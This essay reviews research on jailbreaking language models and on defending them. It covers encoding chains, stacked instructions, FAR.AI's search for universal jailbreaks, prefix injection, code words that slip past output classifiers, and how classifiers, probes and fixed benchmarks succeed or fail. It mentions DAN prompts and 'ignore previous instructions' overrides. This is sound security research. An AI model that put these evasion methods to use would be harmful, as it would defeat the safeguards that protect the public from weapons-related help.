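Franco concludes that safety training has largely fixed the weaknesses that static obfuscation used to exploit. The results support this for the six wrappers on the two models that faced them, but not for static attacks in general. One-shot persuasion did nearly as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. It is static by Timm and colleagues' definition because it uses no feedback from the target, though it is not a wrapper, since the attacker model writes a different text for each request.

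Even in tree search, feedback may have mattered less than the name "adaptive attack" implies. Just over half of the successes on Fable 5 and on Fable 5.1 came at the first step. The attacker model normally writes its first prompts before seeing any reply, so these successes probably owed little to feedback. Unlike the six wrappers, these attacks used a pretext tailored to the particular request.

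Persuasion succeeded much more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may reflect better persuasion rather than a weaker target. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. How the six wrappers would do against Fable 5.1 is unknown.

Fable 5's good score also came partly from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, the success rates were about the same for both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals by the model, but some may have come from a filter in Anthropic's service.

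### Disguised words and changed questions

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, found a similar divide in three models from 2025. They rewrote 81 harmful requests in up to 13 ways and scored each reply as a refusal (0), a partial leak (1/3), a majority leak (2/3) or full compliance (1). The table shows the average score for the plain requests and six of the rewriting methods.

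| Prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Leetspeak | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Payload splitting | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Euphemisms | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |
| Fiction | 54% | 35% | 83% |
| Prevention of the harm | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| How to detect the act | 86% | 87% | 82% |

Leetspeak and payload splitting scored below the plain request on all three models, though some of the differences are tiny. On GPT-5, the drop for payload splitting amounts to one reply out of 81 moving down one level. The drops on Gemini are harder to dismiss. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju read the replies and found that Claude sometimes remarked on the attempt to split the request and then refused, which is a likely reason for the lower scores. Luo and Han's persona wrappers, also recognisable as attacks, did worse than no wrapper on GPT-4o and Claude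 Sonnet 4.

The high scores lower in the table need more caution because much of the total comes from partial credit. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested four framings that supply an innocent purpose, including fiction and prevention. Their average score was 45% on Claude, but only 3% of replies complied fully. On GPT-5, the average was 62%, and 7% of replies complied fully.

Some of the rewritings also change the question. Suppose Old Tom's captain, who has banned advice on eggs, is asked how to tell whether someone has been boiling them. An answer might mention steam, shells in the bin and a pan left on the stove for ten minutes. This reveals a little about the method, but it mostly answers a different and reasonable question. The judge could not properly account for this because Dhahbi and Thimmaraju gave it the category of harm but not the original request. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also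 one of the three models under test, although it agreed with a manual check on 91 of 100 replies. The scores for these framings reflect how freely the models discuss a dangerous subject more than how often an attacker would get the requested instructions.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also conclude that defences are weakest at the output. They divide defences into four checkpoints, which examine the wording and intent of the input and then of the output. However, their prompts for testing the output checkpoints also include an innocent purpose, so the results don't separate the effect of that purpose from the effect of evading the output checkpoints.

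### Chained encodings

If models recognise single tricks, an attacker can combine them. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023 with base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, made the process automatic for encodings. Each of his 20 transformations is reversible, so a program can apply several in a row and later undo them in the opposite order:

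g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s)))

For example, reversing "Cat" gives "taC", ROT13 turns that into "gnP", and base64 turns that into "Z25Q". The prompt explained each step to the model with a harmless sample sentence. For each request, Huang drew 25 chains at random and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

Against 2024 models, this attack succeeded on 83.8% of 320 HarmBench requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 88.1% with GPT-4o. A single chain had a low success rate. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 7% to 9% per try would produce these totals, though the true average was probably higher because requests differ in difficulty. Huang calls the attack adaptive, but the replies did not affect which chains came next, so in the stricter sense it was a static attack with many tries.

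Chaining itself seems to have added little, since trying each of the 20 transformations once on its own did about as well as trying 25 random chains. The main advantage of chains is their number. Twenty transformations allow 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered chains of three different transformations, and although some make no sense, a developer could hardly train a model against each one.

### Stacked instructions

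*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) combines tricks that leave the text readable and tests them on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt asks for a table that contrasts a good reply with a bad one, tells the model it is an expert, and has it rate its confidence in its own answer. For a question about eggs, the model would be told it is a master chef, then asked to write one proper and one improper answer and rate its confidence in what it wrote.

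Shida and colleagues tested seven categories of harm with ten prompts each. The contrasting table alone worked in one category, and adding the expert persona raised this to two. The table with the self-rating worked in five, and so did all three parts together. They report the rise from one category to five as an increase in the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%.

Those percentages are 1/7 and 5/7, counting categories rather than prompts, and the paper does not explain how many of a category's ten prompts had to succeed. With only seven categories, a rise from one to five could be due to chance. The paper also reports results for only one of the three parts on its own, so it does not show that the model resists each part separately.

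Shida and colleagues think the combined tasks overload the model until it stops following its rules. If so, a third task might be expected to strengthen the attack, but adding the persona to the strongest pair did not. Mismatched generalization would explain the results at least as well, since safety training may have included few prompts that combine a contrasting table with a self-rating. A control with equally demanding but unrelated tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

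### FAR.AI's 67 building blocks

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI studied combinations on a far larger scale, testing hosted models with the providers' own filters in place. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published jailbreaks, and wrote software to assemble them.

| Kind of block | Number | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy, which carries the request | 23 | A ship's cookbook lacks its page on boiled eggs, and the model must fill the gap |
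| Addition | 21 | The system prompt makes the model Old Tom |
| Transformation | 17 | The request is in base64, or appears as text in an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | A second message, fixed in advance, asks for more detail |

Each of the 21 additions can be present or absent, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible sets. Pairing each set with each of the 23 core strategies gives about 48 million combinations, before counting transformations or follow-ups. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations at more than 100 million. They allow at most one transformation in each because models tend to lose track of the prompt when several are chained.

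They tested a tiny part of this space in two ways. A random search drew 1,000 combinations, and an experienced red-teamer specified 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the expert could not keep repeating a favourite.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use whatever the stated purpose. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested in three stages:

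1. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 54 of the full 72, or 75%.

A combination that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The early stages reject few good combinations. One that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

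Three automatic evaluators, all using GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three.

### What the two searches found

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search (of 1,000) | Expert's set (of 500) | Average cost by random search |
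|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's advantage is even larger when measured as a share of the combinations tried than as a count. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, against 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert relied on a few blocks that raise the success rate and left out others that do little or lower it. The two searches still produced similar rankings of which domains were weak on which model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the ten pairs of these two models and five domains. A developer who only wants to find the domains where a model is weak could apparently do so without hiring the expert.

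The plain requests rarely worked. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times and counted it as a success if any reply complied. Grok 4.5 complied with 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. The combinations therefore made a large difference on the two weaker models.

The same control suggests what protected the stronger models. Anthropic's service rejected every plain request to Fable 5 before the model produced any text. All four services rejected most plain biological requests this way, and biology is the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. This fits the idea that static attacks have difficulty getting past a filter in front of the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted chemical, nuclear and explosive requests, even though its service rejected fewer than a fifth of the plain ones before the model responded.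 Safety training or later checks must have provided most of the protection in those domains.

Newer versions did not always yield fewer universal jailbreaks than older ones. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. In biology, the expert's set yielded ten on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it yielded at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on July 1 after addressing the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tested the model about two weeks later, so their clean result came after the fix.

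### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and ten near-copies of one idea are not as easy to stumble on as ten separate ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

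Their attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the survivors on about a hundred. The formula also includes a correction for near-copies. The resulting cost, excluding biology, is $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Without the screening, costs are several times higher, up to $6,200 for cyber requests on Gemini. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

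The models rank in the same order under both measures, but the domains do not. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. On the measure that corrects for near-copies, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The technical report also does not support the announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain tested. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in one domain, most of those from random search worked in only one, and none worked in biology.

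The judge's errors probably make the weaker models look better than they are. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for 600 replies. It counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. By the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak with a true success rate α would reach the 75% bar, on average, when

0.764α + 0.023(1 − α) = 0.75

which gives α ≈ 98%. The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, so there even a perfect jailbreak would be expected to score only 67%.

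If this were literally true, hundreds of universal jailbreaks on one model would be very surprising. The judge presumably misses fewer of the replies that strong jailbreaks produce, because those replies are more complete. The ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that a combination could pass even in biology. Still, the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher, and a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4%.

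Errors of this kind are less likely to explain the clean results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The labelled sample included 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the human labellers found no real successes among them after rechecking the disputed cases. Timm and colleagues did not test whether the answers were correct.

### Single texts that still work

A single wrapper is sometimes enough. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain it covered, including chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked unchanged.

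DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also one of the three large models that gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests in the tests of Maple and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Maple and colleagues averaged over many attacks, and most of them may well fail on a model that has one serious weakness. An attacker who learns from a forum which attack works can still use it.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a model tested in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests sent directly. When the researchers began its answer for it with the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

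This resembles prefix injection, except that the attacker writes the agreeable opening instead of persuading the model to write it. That completes the first of the two steps Wei and colleagues described, and the model only has to continue. Chat windows do not normally let users write the model's side of the conversation, but some programming interfaces do, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can do it. The near-perfect rate therefore applies to people with that access.

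### The newest models

For the models of late 2026, the available results mix fixed attacks with others. The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models, and it draws on the attacks to test new releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
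|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are much higher than the 0.04% that the six wrappers achieved on Fable 5. The difference doesn't show that the newer models are weaker, because these attacks come from contestants who could revise their attempts, and some extend over several messages.

In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke at least one model, even with feedback.

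Rankings of this sort can change within months. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, placed Fable 5 at the top of F5's own security index in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which includes newer models, ranks Grok 4.7 High third. A developer whose model fails a test of known attacks can evidently catch up, at least on the attacks in that index. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 show that a new version can also do worse than the one before it.

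## Defences against fixed wrappers and what they cost

A fixed wrapper's text or rule does not change, so a developer who has seen it once can prepare for it. The developer can look for the wrapper in the prompt, train the model to refuse harmful requests that use it, monitor the model while it works, or check the reply. Each of these defences also blocks or delays some people with harmless questions.

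### Screening the prompt

An input classifier should work best against wrappers that are in plain language and have distinctive wording, such as DAN prompts and orders to ignore previous instructions. Standard encodings are harder, but a program can decode them before they reach the classifier, as in DecipherGuard. The classifier can also block a message simply because it is encoded.

Anthropic took that last approach in its 2025 system, which pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* reproduces the input classifier's instructions, which are to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message says, and any conversation too garbled to understand. Like any filter that blocks text that looks encoded, this classifier also stops people with harmless reasons for using ciphers, such as puzzle-setters and students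 of cryptography.

The system's name comes from its "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. A model without safety training writes requests and replies on both kinds of topic. Software and other models then translate them, paraphrase them and put them into known jailbreak formats, sometimes several at once, so the classifiers learn from both obfuscated and plain examples. Robustness generally rose as the researchers added more kinds of transformation. Including harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about the rest without raising more false alarms.

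Input classifiers have trouble when no part of the prompt looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, describes attacks that scatter pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble them, so the request may not be readable until the model starts to reply.

Two older input defences are now mainly of historical interest. Perplexity filters can catch strings of gibberish but not DAN, which is fluent English. Paraphrasing the prompt can break a wrapper that depends on exact wording. Willison describes a 2026 study of attacks that imitate the style of a model's own reasoning. Rewording the attacks cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%. But rewording helped attackers against OpenAI's 2023 patch, because that patch depended on exact wording. Anthropic and OpenAI now use trained classifiers, which can take account of what a user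 is asking for.

A classifier might also do better with a list of tricks to look for. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They sorted the techniques in 1,364 conversations into a taxonomy of seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and encoding. They then showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 detected 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it in the prompt. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 jailbreaks it had missed before and missed two it had caught, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

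However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 more accurate or just more likely to flag any conversation. GPT-5 also remained poor at naming the techniques, identifying on average 22% of the families in a conversation without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

### Training on wrapped examples

If a prompt gets past the input classifier, the next defence is the model's safety training. Developers can put harmful requests inside known wrappers and train the model to refuse them, as Anthropic apparently did with role play for Claude v1.3. This adds no delay and needs no second model. It should work against personas, overrides and any encodings the training covers.

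Training a model against known attacks works less well on formats that the training leaves out. In preliminary experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers trained models to resist red-team attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one of their reasons for turning to classifiers.

They also compared the layers on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the same model with safety training to about 14%. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many participants had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, and safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse a softened question. The classifiers were also an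 early version that blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the comparison overstates how useful they were.

Results from more recent models suggest that safety training can do better than this. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's jailbreaks even in domains where its service blocked few plain requests in advance.

The usual side effect of training a model against fixed wrappers is that it learns to refuse any request in those wrappers, including harmless ones, which is probably why Claude v1.3 failed the question about the unicorn. The obvious remedy is to include harmless requests in the same wrappers during training, and Guo and colleagues' results with GPT-5-Mini support it.

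### Watching the model work

A reasoning model may decode a question in its written reasoning, where a monitor can read it in plain English. The monitor loses this advantage if the model decodes the question without writing out a translation, or writes its reasoning in cipher. Waiting for the monitor to finish before showing the user anything also delays the reply.

A probe scores text for harm using the model's internal state. At each token, it multiplies the numbers in that state by learned weights and adds up the results. Since the model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

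In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe still works when the text is in cipher. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with unencoded conversations about dangerous science, then tried it on five ciphers, including ASCII numbers, swapped neighbouring letters and a random substitution alphabet. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

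| Text and model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 99.90% |
| Cipher, before the model learned to read it | About 60% |
| Cipher, after fine-tuning taught the model to read it | Up to 98.85% |

The researchers did not retrain the probe between the last two tests. Once the model could decode the text, the probe could detect the harmful content, evidently because the model represented it internally in much the same way as before.

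A probe has an advantage over a separate classifier, which may be unable to read a format that the protected model reads easily. A probe fails when the model can't understand the text, but then the model can't give a useful answer either. In principle, when a more capable model learns to read a new format, its probe can read that format too. A probe should also detect persona wrappers well, since the harm signal stayed high in the DAN attacks that Chua and colleagues studied. With CodeAttack, the signal returned only during the reply, so a probe should keep running while the model writes.

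Both AUROC values are high, but the probe ranks the wrong conversation higher in at least 1.15% of pairs in cipher, compared with 0.10% in plain text, which is more than ten times as often. AUROC also doesn't determine what threshold to use for flagging attacks. If encoding lowered every probe score, a threshold chosen on plain text could miss attacks that the probe still ranked correctly.

The probe detects something closer to the model's understanding of the subject and the request than to the user's intent. A chemist and a poisoner can type the same question, and the model's internal state will then be the same for both. Earlier probes often reacted to single technical words. Requiring high scores in several stretches of the conversation reduced this problem and raised the share of harmful conversations caught by about 36% in relative terms, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Long professional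 conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other safeguards because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal state. That may be true of wrappers that weren't designed to evade a probe. In their tests, He and colleagues used no attacks optimised against their probe, and they cite attacks by other researchers that got past defences of this kind.

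### Screening the reply

An output classifier can catch an answer in plain English however the question was encoded, because it only has to read the reply. If the reply is in base64 too, the classifier must decode it, but the reply contains everything needed to do so. A private code is much harder to catch because its key is in the prompt. For example, if the prompt establishes that "lighthouse" means egg and "harbour" means boiling water, the model can advise the user to leave the lighthouse in the harbour for eight minutes. No decoder can recover the recipe from that sentence alone. Attackers used this method on Anthropic's system, with "food flavorings" standing for chemical reagents.

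Anthropic's 2025 design relied on the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. The 2026 design replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt that contains the key to the code.

It is also difficult to stop a harmful reply in time. Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so the classifier scores each partial reply and stops the text when the score gets too high. By then the user may have read something harmful. In a test with 10,000 replies, *Constitutional Classifiers* found that the system stopped too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. During the red-teaming programme, a fault in the surrounding software also let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Before the researchers found the fault, one report looked like a universal jailbreak.

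### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the early version that blocked 44% of traffic, and none found a single jailbreak that got even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then trained a more practical version on chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions in that test.

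The practical version refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%), an increase that could be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Much of that cost came from processing requests, which averaged about 19,000 tokens, compared with about 600 for replies.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system. According to its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included ciphers and encodings aimed at the output classifier, role play, and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded and faced classifiers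 that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

The successor, published in January 2026, resulted from three redesigns. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
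| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final design, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

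final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The saving in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness from the last redesign is less certain. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that they improved on the 2025 design.

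Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with a 2025 rate of 0.38% from a different test. The table gives 0.073% for the older design, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final design refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it.

### Who pays for the false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system blocks one exchange in 2,000. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A million exchanges would then include ten real attempts, and the system would block about 500 exchanges, so at least 490 or so of the blocked exchanges would be innocent.

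People who ask advanced chemistry questions are more likely to be wrongly blocked. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam set, but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. In ordinary conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the mistakes come partly from limited knowledge of the science.

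Developers can loosen the filter or make exceptions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in July, so their clean result in biology applies to the stricter system. Anthropic also lets some users work without these blocks after checking their organisation and its security practices. It runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, which doesn't delay users but finds attacks only after they have happened.

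For some requests, there is no good way to block harmful uses without also blocking legitimate ones. Willison quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris on the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June. The testers used no wrapper. The model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code", and the testers then turned the results into scripts by hand. Moussouris argues that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

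### Whether the problem is solved

Some developers have arguably already solved fixed wrappers as an engineering problem. Six old wrappers almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, and most of the 28 in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* almost never got past Anthropic's classifier. The running overhead has fallen to around 1%. Old wrappers can still succeed against models whose developers have not done this work. In the Rome experiment, DAN prompts from the early days of ChatGPT worked in 7 of 22 conversations with Minerva-7B.

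Some of the 28 templates did get past the classifier, however. Complex ciphers passed in 52% to 92% of attempts, though they reduced the model's ability by about a third. One prompt-injection template passed in 84% of attempts on two of the three models and reduced their ability by only 10% to 14%. Passing the classifier doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, but because the templates are fixed, anyone who obtains one can reuse it until Anthropic updates the classifier. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers, who had written them to get past deployed safeguards.

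The problem is therefore solved only for wrappers that a developer already knows about, and keeping it solved takes continual work. Defences that depend on having seen a format before are vulnerable again whenever a new one appears. These include most safety training and, to a lesser extent, separate classifiers. The cipher results suggest that probes will make new formats easier to deal with, since the probe needed no retraining. So far that evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and from attackers who were not trying to fool the probe.

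## What a good score on a fixed suite does not show

A fixed suite contains only wrappers that somebody has already collected. If any of them works on a model, the tester has found a weakness, but if the model resists them all, the tester has learned only that these particular wrappers failed.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

Suppose a provider bans egg advice, and a tester uses 60 different wrappers to ask its model how to boil an egg. A single good recipe is enough to show that people can get round the ban. But 60 refusals don't show that the ban is secure, because no list includes every wrapper that someone might write.

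Timm and colleagues built their standard for safeguards on the premise that a model can pass and still be insecure. They hold that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already use publicly described defences against the same attacks.

A failure counts against the model only if the judge graded the response correctly, and a pass may mean only that the model couldn't understand the template or encoding around the request. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

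### How a public suite wears out

Once a suite is public, developers can, even in good faith, train on its prompts, block its wording or adjust a defence until the score improves. A researcher who tries twenty versions of a filter and keeps the one that scores best on a public suite has fitted the filter to it, even if the suite's prompts were never in the training data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published sets and 145 new ones written for the study. Every classifier did substantially worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%.

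Chance can't explain a drop of 57 percentage points, since with 145 prompts it would shift the result by only about 8 points either way. The researchers suspect overfitting, and possibly that some of the public prompts were in the classifier's training data. However, the public prompts mostly stated their harmful purpose openly, while the new ones hid it in a context, so the new prompts were harder as well as unfamiliar. Testing new prompts written in the old style would help separate the two effects.

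Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret, partly to prevent overfitting, and let authorised auditors examine the evidence. Secrecy slows overfitting but doesn't stop it completely, because the provider of a hosted model receives every prompt that testers send to it.

### What no successes in 1,000 tries allows

Statistics can limit how much a clean result might hide, provided that the tester draws attacks at random from a defined set. In Timm and colleagues' random search, none of 1,000 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all the possible combinations worked, the chance of missing them all in n random draws would be

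P(no successes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 draws, the bound is about 0.3%. The space contains more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% of it is more than 300,000 combinations.

| Random draws, none successful | 95% upper bound | Working combinations this allows in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13.9 million |
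| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |

The bound is the maximum number of working combinations that the result allows, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. But even if 100,000 of the 100 million combinations worked, a search of this size would find none of them 37% of the time. If only one worked, a tester would have to try 95 million combinations to have a 95% chance of finding it.

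The $14,000 that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives for these two models is a bound of the same kind, expressed as a price.

### What the bound assumes

The bound requires random draws from the whole space. Timm and colleagues spread their draws evenly over 23 core strategies. This does not weaken the overall bound, but it leaves only 43 or 44 draws per strategy, so up to about 7% of the combinations built on any one strategy could still work.

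Uniform sampling also favours prompts with many additions. Of the roughly 2.1 million possible sets of additions, only 1,562 contain three or fewer. A uniform sample of 1,000 prompts would contain, on average, less than one that simple, though a person writing a jailbreak by hand might well start with one.

Timm and colleagues' judge missed many real successes, so the 0.3% bound strictly applies only to combinations that this judge would have passed. If the whole procedure detected only half of the real universal jailbreaks, the bound would double to 0.6%, or 600,000 combinations. A combination that works on a third of requests falls below the 75% bar and isn't counted, though it could still be useful to an attacker who wants one answer.

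The bound also applies only to the tested versions and settings, and to attacks that combine FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. It does not cover attacks that use an idea from outside that collection.

Finally, attackers start with what has worked before and try variations on whatever partly works, rather than sampling at random. The expert's 500 combinations, which failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are therefore probably better evidence about skilled attackers than the random search is. But because the expert chose them deliberately, their failure can't be used to calculate a bound on how many of the untested combinations would work.

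### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them with fixed attacks or automated searches not designed for the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

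All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposed a prompt, scored the defended system's response, kept the most promising attempts and used them to write the next ones. One automated version trained an attacker model by rewarding it for progress, another evolved a pool of prompts, and a third used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. In the fourth version, people carried out the loop.

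| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
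| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

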